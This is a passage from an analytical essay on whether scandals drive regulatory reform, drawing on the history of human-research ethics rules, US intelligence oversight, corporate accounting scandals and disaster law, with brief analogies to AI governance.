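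The article appeared four months after the Surgeon General's order, so it cannot have caused the order. But Beecher had given a talk on the same theme at a conference in March 1965, six months before the advisory council met. The next day, two prominent doctors held a press conference to accuse him of "gross and irresponsible exaggeration", and the row attracted national publicity (American College of Surgeons, 2022). The *Journal of the American Medical Association* then rejected the article. Frankel, who interviewed the people who made the policy, does not list the talk among their reasons, though officials may well have noticed the row. He concludes that the momentum within the service was already strong when the article came out.

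Beecher also did not want the reforms that the scandal-led account credits him with achieving. In 1958 he told colleagues at Harvard that research ethics was too complex for rigid rules. In his article he argued that a responsible investigator protected patients better than consent did. He gave no references for the 22 studies he described, partly to spare the researchers legal trouble. PRIM&R's *Beecher's Bombshell* (2016) quotes Stark's view that he was an "elitist" who wanted to preserve doctors' discretion and hoped to improve their priorities.

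Another of his examples shows how weak a safeguard committee approval and signed consent could be. From the 1950s, researchers gave a mild strain of hepatitis to newly admitted children at the Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. The infection was so common there that the researchers expected most of the children to catch it anyway, and they argued that those in the research ward would get better care. The parents had consented, but the National Academies report that the form may have misled them, and that children who took part went to the top of a long waiting list for admission. That gave parents who could not cope at home a strong reason to sign. Review bodies had approved the work before Beecher wrote about it, and it continued afterwards.

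### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the Public Health Service began to study the effects of untreated syphilis. It recruited about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, most of them poor sharecroppers. Of these, 399 had syphilis, and the 201 who did not served as a comparison group. The doctors did not tell the men what disease they had. They said they were treating "bad blood", a local term for various ailments, and offered free meals, medical examinations and burial money in return for permission to perform autopsies. They described painful diagnostic spinal taps as a special treatment. When penicillin became available as a cure in the 1940s, the service withheld it and tried to stop the men from getting it elsewhere. By the usual estimates, syphilis killed between 28 and 100 of the men. Some infected their wives, and some children were born with the disease.

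Doctors could read about the study while it was going on. Its staff published their first results in 1936 and reported more every few years, in ordinary medical journals, under titles that included the words "untreated syphilis". Any reader could work out that the researchers were letting men go without a cure. In 1965 a young Detroit doctor, Irwin Schatz, wrote to the service to protest and received no reply. A scandal requires people who find the conduct wrong, and for 36 years most readers of these journals seem to have found it unremarkable.

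Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the service in San Francisco, heard about the study from colleagues and complained to his superiors in 1966. They summoned him to Atlanta, where an official lectured him on the value of the research. He left the service and wrote again in 1968. This time the Centers for Disease Control, which by then ran the study, convened a panel of doctors in February 1969. One member argued for treating the men, but the others decided to continue the study. Officials then sought the support of the county's doctors without asking the men.

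By then the service required universities to have an investigator's colleagues check his judgement, but that 1966 policy applied to research it paid others to do, and the 1953 rules applied to the Clinical Center. The historian Susan Lederer titles her section on Tuskegee in *The Cold War and Beyond* "Public Health Service Exemption From Research Controls". Review by fellow doctors also might not have helped, since the 1969 panel was a group of medical experts who weighed the study's risks and benefits and approved it.

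Buxtun gave his documents to a reporter he knew at the Associated Press, which ran Jean Heller's story on 25 July 1972. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the parent of the Public Health Service, appointed an outside panel the following month. In October the panel advised ending the study, and the department did so in November. Exposure was necessary to stop this particular harm, since six years of complaints inside the service had failed and the study ended within four months of the story.

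### What Tuskegee added to the rules

It is less clear that the exposure of Tuskegee was necessary for the rules. Officials had kept revising the 1966 policy, and in April 1971 the department extended it to all its grants and contracts that put human subjects at risk. NIH (1971) published a guide to the wider policy that December. Frankel's study of how the policy developed came out in February 1972, five months before the newspaper story, so hindsight about Tuskegee cannot have influenced it.

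| | Before July 1972 | By 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee review | A condition of Public Health Service grants from 1966 and of all the department's grants and contracts from 1971 | Required by regulation and by statute |
| Consent | Part of the same conditions, which set out its basic elements in 1971 | Required by regulation |
| National commission on ethics | Proposed in the Senate in 1968, never enacted | Created in 1974, disbanded in 1978 |
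| Stated principles for all research | None from the government | The Belmont Report |

*Research Implications*, a page from the Centers for Disease Control's history of the Tuskegee study, lists informed consent and review by committee among the changes that followed the study. These changes became regulations in 1974, but universities that received NIH money would already have been familiar with most of them.

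Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, opened hearings on human experimentation in February 1973. Buxtun testified, as did two men from the study, and other witnesses described research on prisoners and brain surgery meant to change behaviour. Kennedy wanted a permanent national board with power over all federally funded research on human beings, but the department preferred to keep control of its own rules. They compromised: the department published formal regulations on 30 May 1974, and Kennedy accepted a temporary commission in place of the board. President Nixon signed the National Research Act on 12 July 1974, two years after the story.

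The National Research Act of 1974 required institutions applying for Public Health Service research money to have a review board. It also created an eleven-member commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. In 1979 the commission's Belmont Report named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons is the basis for informed consent, and beneficence requires researchers to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research. Of the three, it most clearly reflects the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the government had picked poor Black men for research that could not benefit them. In 1991, sixteen federal departments and agencies adopted a single version of the regulations on human research, known as the Common Rule.

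Stark argues that the Tuskegee story pushed through legislation that had been in preparation for years, and the record largely supports her. Without the story, the department would probably have kept tightening its grant conditions every two or three years, as it had since 1966, and American universities would have had much the same committees. But it seems much less likely that Congress would have passed a statute in 1974, because a proposal for a national commission had failed in 1968 and officials had shown no wish to have outsiders write principles for them. The principle of justice might also have taken far longer to appear, since the policies of 1966 to 1971 dealt with consent and risk and barely addressed which people researchers chose.

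The reform also left gaps, some of them close to the original offence. Kennedy's permanent board never came into being. The Act gave injured subjects no right to compensation, and the Tuskegee men had to sue, settling for about 10 million dollars in 1974. Privately funded research stayed outside the rules unless it involved products that the Food and Drug Administration regulated. Stark notes that the rules protected living people who took part in studies but largely ignored people whose data or genetic material researchers used. The Havasupai tribe later sued Arizona State University over research on its members' genetic material that went beyond what they had agreed to. The government did not substantially revise the rules until 2017.

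Stark, who has applied this history to AI, argues that for decades scientists and officials disagreed less about what the rules should be than about whether the profession or the government should enforce them. Beecher wanted the profession to do it, and his side lost. She compares his campaign with the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023, and with some industry leaders' wish to set the terms of their own regulation. She also thinks AI rules need a built-in way of being updated, given how long the research rules went without one. The comparison is generous to the companies in one respect, because Beecher became known for exposing misconduct in his own profession.

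### Social science and the missing harm

Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials took rules designed to prevent medical abuses and applied them to interviews, surveys and oral history without evidence that such work was hurting people. In Washington Monthly's *What Are Institutional Review Boards and Why Should We Care* (2013), he adds that the boards frighten social scientists away from hard-hitting research. If he is right, extending the rules to social science was an anticipatory measure that went wrong.

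Frankel's account partly supports the other side. In September 1965 Congressman Cornelius Gallagher told the Surgeon General that he was investigating the personality tests and questionnaires used in federally funded research. He thought they invaded people's privacy and might be compulsory. His complaint came before the 1966 policy, though it concerned privacy and pressure more than injury. Behavioural scientists protested that they could not study people without asking personal questions, and that much of social psychology depended on deceiving its subjects. In December 1966 the Surgeon General confirmed that the policy covered their work but allowed some studies to go ahead without fully informed consent.

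Defenders of review can also point to the sociologist Laud Humphreys. In the 1960s he watched men having sex in public toilets, traced some of them through their car number plates, and later interviewed them at home in disguise, claiming to be conducting a health survey. If exposed, the men could have lost their marriages or jobs, or been arrested. None of them is known to have suffered for it, so the case is evidence only of risk. It justifies some check on covert research, but it is a much weaker reason to make a historian seek approval to interview a retired politician, who can simply refuse to answer.

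Schrag's critics on the boards do not always defend how the boards work. AAUP's *Regulated Research*, a review of his book by an anthropologist who sits on one, says the boards exist to protect people from harm, but also calls the process "dreaded and often derided". Stark, who sat in on the meetings of three boards, told Rubenstein that about 95 per cent of studies are approved with modifications, and she suggested exempting oral history and observational research. Times Higher Education's *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), a review of her book, notes her finding that details such as typing errors could affect a committee's moral judgement of a researcher.

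The 2017 revision of the Common Rule gave Schrag part of what he wanted by removing oral history, journalism and biography from its definition of research. But he complained in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017) that the government's 2011 proposals, which began the revision, would not have made boards base their decisions on evidence or share what they learned with one another. Tapscott (2025), in *“Beneficence” and Its Discontents*, doubts that any reform will work, because social scientists disagree about what counts as a harm or a benefit, and much of their work consists of arguing about it.

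## Did oversight of intelligence agencies come from scandals?

Doctors published results from the Tuskegee syphilis study while it was still going on, so outsiders could have objected. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947, works in secret, and an employee who describes its work in public may be committing a crime. The CIA should therefore be the part of government most likely to need a scandal before it changes.

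Much of the oversight of intelligence agencies followed a scandal, but efforts to restrain them began earlier. In December 1974, Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and investigations, new committees and new laws followed. The usual account is that Congress had left the CIA alone until then. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* gives a version of this, in which Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves before the press reports of the 1970s. But before Hersh's story appeared, senators had been proposing an oversight committee for twenty years, the Supreme Court had limited domestic wiretapping, and both houses had passed the first law to restrain the CIA.

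### Mansfield's committee

In the CIA's early years, a few senior members of Congress's armed services and appropriations committees oversaw it through subcommittees that seldom met and usually kept no transcript. According to *The Agency and the Hill* (Snider, 2008), a history published by the CIA, the agency wanted more attention from these members than it got. Its legislative counsel recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen".

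Mike Mansfield, a first-term senator from Montana, proposed a joint committee of both houses to oversee intelligence in 1953, 1954 and 1955, though no scandal had prompted him. Time's *Cloak & Naggers* quotes his argument that "secrecy for secrecy's sake" left Congress unable to tell a fine intelligence service from a very poor one. By 1956 he had 35 co-sponsors, an official review of government organisation had recommended a joint committee, and the Senate Rules Committee had backed him 7 to 2. The Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026) says the Republican caucus broke with President Eisenhower to support the bill.

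In 1956 the Senate rejected Mike Mansfield's proposal for a joint committee to oversee the CIA by 59 votes to 27, and ten of the co-sponsors voted against it. Richard Russell, who ran the armed services committee, said it would be better to abolish the agency than to let every member of Congress have its secrets. Leverett Saltonstall, his predecessor, said he might learn things "which I personally would rather not have". Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had supplied talking points for the opposition and urged Russell to hold a subcommittee meeting before the debate as "a good psychological move".

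There were many proposals for oversight (Kingdon's "policy stream") but few recognized problems (his "problem stream"). The proposals continued, and CIA's *Watchdog Committee Question* counts an average of more than twenty resolutions per Congress for a joint intelligence committee over the five Congresses before 1965.

### Exposures that changed little

In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Congress did not respond by overseeing the agency more closely. Dulles had described the plan to a House appropriations subcommittee in January and to the armed services subcommittee in March, so the members in charge could hardly complain that nobody had told them. Snider finds only one member of Congress on record as objecting beforehand, Senator William Fulbright. President Kennedy replaced Dulles, appointed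 his own commission of inquiry, and revived a White House advisory board on intelligence. Mansfield, by then the Senate majority leader and an ally of the president, told reporters that it was no time for a congressional investigation and refused to support a bill for the committee he had spent years proposing.

In February 1967, the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the National Student Association, a large American student organisation, since the early 1950s. Unlike the Bay of Pigs, this was plainly a scandal, because the agency had covertly used Americans at home. President Johnson appointed a small committee, and within weeks he accepted its advice that no federal agency should secretly fund American educational or voluntary bodies. The disclosure changed this practice but not how the agency was supervised. In 1966, the Foreign Relations Committee had asked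 for seats on Russell's CIA subcommittee. Russell threatened a fight on the Senate floor, then invited three members of the committee as guests. They soon stopped coming because, as Fulbright complained, the CIA never revealed anything significant there.

In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the army was secretly spying on civilians. Senate investigators found that soldiers had infiltrated civil rights groups and spied on members of Congress. The army quietly ended the programme, and the exposure led to no permanent oversight. In all these cases the executive branch quickly dealt with the immediate embarrassment, which helped end the opportunity for reform.

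### What had changed before December 1974

By the early 1970s the CIA's protectors in Congress were dying or retiring. Russell died in January 1971, and voters were electing younger members who opposed the Vietnam War and distrusted the executive branch. At the end of that year the agency's legislative counsel, John Maury, warned his superiors that "our aging and harassed protectors" could no longer shield the agency as they had before. The chairman of the House armed services committee had just given his CIA subcommittee to Lucien Nedzi, a younger liberal from Michigan, who visited the agency's headquarters often and held substantive hearings. Snider thinks the old system would probably have been replaced during the 1970s even without the later investigations, perhaps by something like Nedzi's subcommittee.

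A criminal trial produced the first legal limit. The government was prosecuting three men over the bombing of a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and when defence lawyers asked about surveillance, it admitted recording one defendant's calls without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith ordered it to hand over the recordings. On 19 June 1972 the Supreme Court upheld his order without dissent, in a decision known as the Keith ruling. The Court held that the attorney general's approval could not replace a warrant when the government was watching a domestic group. It did not decide what the rule should be for foreign powers and their agents.

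On 17 June 1972, police caught five men burgling the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. All five had connections with the CIA, and the investigations showed that the White House had asked the agency to obstruct the FBI. Watergate also led the CIA to examine its own past. In May 1973 the new director, James Schlesinger, learned that the agency had unknowingly helped one of the Watergate organisers prepare a different break-in. He was furious, and ordered his staff to report anything else that might cause trouble. Their reports filled 693 pages and became known as the "family jewels". They described mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting people, and dealings with organised crime over plans to kill Castro.

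William Colby, who succeeded Schlesinger, told four of the senior members responsible for the agency about these pages. Only Nedzi asked to read them. All four accepted Colby's assurance that the activities had ended, and did nothing more. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) recounts that when Schlesinger tried to brief John Stennis, Russell's successor, fully on operations abroad, Stennis replied, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me". Telling these overseers privately had no more effect than Peter Buxtun's letters to the Public Health Service.

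The first law resulted from a leak about Chile. In April 1974 CIA director William Colby told Representative Lucien Nedzi's subcommittee, in closed session, that the CIA had used propaganda to try to stop Salvador Allende from winning the 1970 Chilean election. Congressman Michael Harrington used a House rule to read the transcript, then disclosed its substance. Congress responded with the Hughes-Ryan amendment to a foreign aid bill. It barred the CIA from covert operations, meaning secret efforts to influence events abroad, unless the president personally approved each one in a formal "finding" and reported it to six congressional committees. Senator John Stennis tried to remove the clause and failed.

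Both houses of Congress had passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment by the middle of December 1974, before Hersh's story appeared. President Ford signed it on 30 December, eight days after the story, and Johnson places the law amid the newspaper's allegations about domestic spying. Hughes-Ryan did need a leak, though a smaller one than is usually credited, and Harrington had something to leak only because Nedzi had held a hearing.

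### The investigations of 1975

Hersh's story of 22 December reported a huge domestic CIA operation against the antiwar movement, with files on as many as 10,000 Americans. It drew on the "family jewels", which nobody at the agency had mentioned to Ford. The old CIA subcommittees had kept too few records to defend their supervision. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to give the investigation to a special committee under Frank Church of Idaho, and it appointed none of the subcommittees' leaders to that committee.

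The Church Committee worked for 15 months and interviewed about 800 people. It found far more than Hersh had reported, including plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal interception of cables, and files on more than a million Americans. It also exposed Cointelpro, an FBI programme that ran smear campaigns against civil rights leaders, antiwar activists, the Klan and others from 1956 to 1971. According to *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history, Church opened the first televised hearing by displaying a CIA poison dart gun. In an interview that August, he warned that surveillance technology could "make tyranny total in America" (Levin Center, *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, 2021). Townley, in a thesis on the investigation, concludes that public opinion played an important part in that year's events.

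Church had called the CIA a "rogue elephant", but his committee rejected the phrase in its final report. It found that the agency had sometimes broken the law but had generally responded to direction from the executive branch. That finding strengthened the case for outside checks, because tighter presidential control was a poor remedy for an agency that had often done what presidents wanted.

The House investigation went worse than the Senate's. The House put Nedzi in charge, and in June 1975 the *New York Times* reported that he had known about the "family jewels" for a year. His colleagues revolted, and Otis Pike of New York replaced him. Pike asked whether the agencies were worth their cost and had predicted the events they were supposed to predict. The Senate had largely left these questions alone, but Pike fought constantly with the White House and the Republicans on his committee.

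### How the window closed

On 23 December 1975, gunmen shot and killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, outside his home. The magazine *CounterSpy* and an Athens newspaper had already published his name. The Church Committee had not named him, but the agency's defenders used his death to argue that the investigations were putting lives at risk.

Five weeks later the House voted by 246 to 124 to suppress Pike's report. He had been about to publish it without the security review he had agreed to. Somebody leaked it to the journalist Daniel Schorr, and the *Village Voice* printed it in February. The House held 11 days of hearings on the leak and made every member of the committee and 32 of its staff testify, but never found the source. Most members ignored the report's recommendations, which included a permanent oversight committee.

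In the Senate, Stennis and his allies tried to save the old subcommittees. Barry Goldwater, who sat on the Church Committee, wrote to Stennis that "the less we know about the CIA" the better off the country was. In April 1976 the Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to replace the proposed permanent committee with a temporary one that would study whether a permanent one was needed. Mansfield, who was about to retire, brought the rivals together to draft a compromise. According to Time's *A Watchdog at Last*, the new committee would share oversight of the FBI with the judiciary committee and of military intelligence with the armed services committee, but it alone would oversee the CIA and authorise its budget. The Senate approved the compromise by 72 votes to 22 on 19 May 1976.

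The House created its own intelligence committee in July 1977, by 227 votes to 171. By then, Speaker Thomas O'Neill mainly wanted the House to have a committee that could receive the intelligence and bills already going to the Senate's committee.

### The wiretap court and the three-page law

Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had authorised wiretaps for national security without going to a judge. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of October 1978 ended this for most taps inside the United States. The government now had to convince a special court of federal judges, sitting in secret, that its target was a foreign power or an agent of one. Church's findings made the political case for the law. The Keith ruling had already given the government a legal reason to want one, because its lawyers could no longer be sure which warrantless taps a court would later declare illegal. Ford's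 attorney general, Edward Levi, had supported a similar bill in 1976. A law on foreign-intelligence wiretaps might therefore have come without Hersh's reporting, but probably later and with weaker limits.

Reformers also wanted a full legal charter setting out what each agency could and could not do, and their draft ran to 276 pages. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and a month later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Carter then asked Congress to lift "unwarranted restraints" on intelligence gathering. The law that passed, the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, was three pages long, according to Johnson. It required the agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned operations.

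Carter's 1978 executive order had already imposed nearly the same duty as the 1980 Act. The Act also benefited the CIA by cutting the number of committees that received reports on covert action from eight to two. Snider suggests that the executive branch might have resisted the Act if the new committees had not shown over four years that they could keep secrets. Six years after Hersh's story, the committees' discretion probably helped the law pass more than the scandal did.

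### Iran-contra

The next big scandal broke in November 1986, when the Lebanese magazine *Al Shiraa* revealed that Washington was secretly selling weapons to Iran to get American hostages freed. Later that month the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, at a time when Congress had forbidden such aid. The White House had hidden the arms sales from both intelligence committees for ten months. Lee Hamilton, an active chairman of the House committee, had heard rumours of the contra operation but accepted White House denials. Johnson concludes that overseers should have officials testify under oath in such cases.

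In 1989 Congress created an independent inspector general at the CIA, who would send the congressional intelligence committees regular reports and tell them if the director blocked an investigation. The agency had employed an inspector general since 1952, but the committees had not received the office's reports. In 1991 Congress required every presidential finding authorizing covert action to be in writing, banned retroactive findings, and made presidents disclose any outside parties they used.

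The investigators had also wanted a firm 48-hour deadline for telling Congress about a covert action. The Justice Department claimed that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over the timing. After a dispute that lasted nearly four years and included a veto, the law kept its old phrase, "in a timely fashion", which an accompanying report explained as "within a few days". Congress therefore got less than it had asked for on the issue closest to the original offence, and presidents remained free to claim a constitutional right to wait longer.

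### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The first was an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The records included phone numbers, times and durations but not what people said. The order came from the secret court that Congress had set up under FISA. The government had persuaded the court's judges that a section of the 2001 Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, allowed it to collect everyone's call records.

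Unlike the overseers of 1974, the intelligence committees knew about this programme, and most of their leaders defended it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, thought it was wrong. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013), published in the same month as the first Snowden stories, reported that the committee had stopped its former general counsel from describing on the record how the committee worked.

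Reform still took two years. In July 2013 the House narrowly rejected a proposal to cut off the programme's money, and a reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014. Then a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and the section the government relied on was due to expire on 1 June 2015. Congress had set an expiry date years earlier, so members who wanted to keep any of that power had to vote to renew it. President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June.

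The USA FREEDOM Act ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to search for particular numbers and their contacts. The law also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and required officials to publish the court's important opinions where possible. Snowden had also exposed the NSA's much larger programmes for collecting the content of foreigners' communications, which pick up messages to and from Americans as well, but the law left those in place.

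### Patrols, alarms and shocks

| Reform | Exposure before it | Time between | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes-Ryan amendment, 1974 | Leak of testimony on Chile, 1974 | Months | Failed bills of 1971 to restrict CIA operations |
| Senate committee, 1976 | Hersh's story, 1974 | 17 months | Mansfield's proposal of 1953 |
| FISA, 1978 | Hersh's story, 1974 | Nearly 4 years | Keith ruling of 1972 |
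| Intelligence Oversight Act, 1980 | Hersh's story, 1974 | Nearly 6 years | Carter's order of 1978 |
| CIA inspector general, 1989 | Iran-contra, 1986 | 3 years | Internal inspector general |
| Covert action rules, 1991 | Iran-contra, 1986 | Nearly 5 years | Duty of "timely" notice |
| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | Snowden, 2013 | 2 years | Expiry date in the Patriot Act |

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways Congress supervises agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups notice violations and complain. The paper found that Congress relied mostly on fire alarms, which is sensible where the people affected know what has happened to them, as a farmer does when he loses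 a subsidy. But people whose letters the CIA had opened and resealed didn't know they had anything to complain about.

Intelligence therefore has few alarms, and Congress has had to rely on patrols, or routine checks. Johnson, who worked for the Church Committee, counts about three years of intense investigation prompted by alarms between 1975 and 2003, compared with 28 years of patrolling. His count measures effort rather than findings. Patrols did not expose the domestic spying, the Iran arms sales or the phone records programme. In 1974 the few overseers who knew of the abuses kept quiet, in 1986 officials deceived the committees, and in 2013 the committees knew but could not or would not tell the public. More patrolling might have helped in the first two cases, but in the third the committees had approved what they saw.

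Johnson later developed these observations into what he calls a shock theory, described in Lawfare's review of his book *Spy Watching*. A scandal or disaster jolts legislators into acting as firefighters, they patrol more closely for a while, and then their attention fades until the next shock. Congress "tends to be a reactive institution", he said in a 2013 article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, quoted in the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight*. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 fit the theory well, although they were more a disaster than a scandal. Simon (2013) counts at least twelve major groups that called for structural reform of the intelligence agencies between 1991 and 2001, but Congress did not restructure the agencies until 2004.

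The shock theory fits the earlier cases less well. The Bay of Pigs, *Ramparts* and army spying were all shocks, but none produced a lasting increase in oversight. Saying they were too small explains this only if the size of a shock is measured by something other than the response. Oversight also did not fade entirely after 1976, since FISA and the 1980 Act came years later and the new committees went on reviewing budgets every year. This fits Downs's prediction that programmes begun at a peak of public interest outlast that interest.

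Amy Zegart attributes the fading to what members of Congress need for re-election. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), she points out that voters seldom care about intelligence, few interest groups lobby on it, and members cannot tell their constituents what they have done. Only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. The House intelligence committee held 23 hearings in 2005, while the foreign affairs committee held 104. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that nobody ever got a bridge built by serving on the intelligence committees (Good Authority).

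Zegart concedes that hearing counts are a rough measure, because staff do much of their work by telephone and the prospect of a hearing may stop an agency from doing something foolish. Her explanation still accounts for the long quiet periods. It can also account for the bursts of activity, because a scandal briefly draws voters' attention to intelligence. Church, for example, announced his candidacy for president halfway through his investigation.

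### Why leaks matter, and what worked without them

In most fields, legislators can check an agency's account against what companies, journalists and researchers know. Zegart told Henry Farrell that on intelligence, legislators "know only what the executive branch chooses to tell them". AI companies have a similar advantage when they alone hold the records of what their systems did. A leak gives the public information without anyone having to ask for it, but it depends on an insider who disapproves. Abuses that every insider thought justified may never have come out. The known scandals are therefore a biased sample, and so are the known successes of oversight, since few outsiders hear about an operation that a committee quietly stopped.

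Congress has tried to create ways of exposing abuse that do not depend on the press. It created a statutory inspector general for the CIA in 1989, and a 1998 law let CIA employees take complaints to the intelligence committees through the inspector general. These channels help most when overseers do not know about the abuse. They would have been much less useful to someone with Snowden's complaint, which was about a programme that the committees and the surveillance court had already accepted.

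Some checks did not need a leak. The Keith ruling depended on a defendant's right to ask about wiretaps, and the 2015 deadline came from an expiry date that Congress had set in advance. Hamilton's committee also did what McCubbins and Schwartz called police patrol oversight. Shortly before the Iran-contra story broke, it suspected the CIA of moving money between purposes without proper notice, and it secured a law barring the agency from spending money on any activity for which Congress had refused funds.

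Outside auditing, another check on the agencies, made little progress with or without a scandal. The General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress, gave up auditing the CIA in 1962 because the agency would not give it meaningful access. Senators reopened the question in 1977, and after Iran-contra, members of both houses introduced bills to give the auditors access. Snider records that the bills went no further than the intelligence committees, which by then saw the auditors as competitors.

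## How often do scandals change the rules, and are the rules good?

Drug safety, medical research and intelligence all had famous scandals, so their histories cannot show how often a scandal changes anything. Measuring that requires a list that also includes forgotten scandals. Hail and colleagues compiled one for business, covering 26 countries up to 2015, three of them from as early as 1800. It records both corporate scandals and new rules on accounting, disclosure and investor protection.

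### Two centuries of corporate scandals

Hail and colleagues began with published histories of accounting. They then searched leading newspapers in each country for terms such as "accounting fraud" and "creative accounting", usually with the help of students at local universities. Portugal had no searchable archive for much of the period, so the team skimmed the Friday editions of one newspaper in the National Library in Lisbon. Finally, they asked local experts to look for gaps.

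An episode counted as an accounting scandal if it involved financial reporting, was illegal or morally wrong by local standards, hurt outsiders such as shareholders, and caused a public outcry. Two researchers classified each case separately. The list also includes other corporate scandals, such as bribery and insider trading, but leaves out political scandals and general financial crises.

They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new rules. The countries together averaged 4.2 scandals and 2.4 rules a year from 1800 to 1969, and 33.1 and 14.7 a year from 1970 to 2015. Some of the increase probably comes from longer newspapers, better archives, and countries that joined the sample late. Still, the totals make it unlikely that a scandal is enough to bring reform. Even if each rule had come from a different scandal, more than half of the scandals would have led to no rule. The true share is uncertain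 because one law can respond to several scandals.

To find out which tended to come first, Hail and colleagues used a Granger causality test, which checked whether recent scandals in a country helped to predict a new rule there after allowing for the country's wealth, its inflation and its own recent rules. A country with at least one scandal in each of the previous three years was 6 per cent more likely to adopt a new rule than a country with none. A similar run of recent rules was a stronger predictor, making another rule 13 per cent more likely. The Public Health Service's revisions of its research policy between 1966 and 1971 fit this pattern.

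A scandal was also 12 per cent more likely after a run of new rules. Managers may move their misconduct to areas that a new rule does not cover, governments may fail to enforce the rule, or it may backfire. A rule can also turn ordinary behaviour into an offence, so more scandals can mean that it is working. American companies used to treat bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business. Congress outlawed these bribes in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and the securities regulator brought 8 cases in the next ten years and more than 50 within twenty.

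Hail and colleagues admit that they cannot separate these explanations with their data, yet they conclude that "regulations do not curb corporate misconduct". The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many scandals there would have been without the rules.

### Why a forecast is not a cause

The link from scandals to rules is also fragile. When Hail and colleagues allowed for trends that affected all countries in the same year, the link was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. For accounting scandals and accounting rules alone, it disappeared when they added any controls beyond fixed differences between countries. They found no link before 1946, or in the years after 1970 taken alone.

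The study may have found no link between scandals and later rules after 1970 because scandals had become so common that few quiet years were left for comparison. Britain had only six years without a scandal between 1970 and 2015. Scandals predicted rules in emerging markets but not in developed ones. When each country was tested separately, the link appeared in 14 of the 26.

Even if scandals strongly predicted new rules, that would not prove they cause them. A stock market crash may expose frauds that rising prices had hidden and may also turn voters against business, so that both the scandal and the law result from the crash. Hail and colleagues controlled for financial crises, which made little difference, but a simple marker for the year a crisis began is a crude measure of public anger. Their series also omits whether a bill already existed, who was pushing it, and how its wording changed.

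One of their additional tests helps show whether a country would have adopted a rule without a scandal of its own, which single cases leave open. New rules in Britain predicted new rules in the other countries, but British scandals did not. Governments evidently copy one another. After the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in response to accounting frauds, Canada, Germany, France, Australia and Italy introduced similar laws. A count of each country's own scandals could record such a law as reform without a scandal, even though an American scandal had started the process.

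### Laws that pay for the last disaster

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, and later examined the contents of American disaster law in *Lessons of Disaster*. Birkland found that Congress mostly paid for damage already done. Experts wanted it to spend more on mitigation, which reduces the damage from future disasters through measures such as stronger building codes and limits on construction in floodplains.

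Congress passed a general relief law in 1950 and expanded it repeatedly, but gave little attention to mitigation across all types of hazard until the Stafford Act of 1988. That act provided mitigation money only after a disaster, as an extra 10 per cent on top of certain repair grants. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised the extra to 15 per cent but still released it only after a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending on mitigation under this programme was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. A later study by an institute of building experts estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation brings four dollars in benefits.

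Birkland explains this mainly by politics. Voters reward officials for quick relief, and few people outside the profession campaign for mitigation. Reconstruction is the best time to build more safely, but residents want their town back as it was. A mitigation programme can also be cut despite apparent success. In 1997 the federal emergency agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. Seattle took part and suffered relatively little damage in a 2001 earthquake, which supporters credited to the programme. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective.

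How often disasters change the rules therefore depends on what counts as a change. Big disasters regularly lead to spending laws, but much more rarely to laws that would make the next disaster less harmful. Birkland (2009) writes that events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina create pressure to "do something", but that officials may not draw the correct lessons from them.

### Three nuclear accidents

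Nuclear accidents allow a closer comparison, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed each time. The results were very different, according to a review of historical crises in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics.

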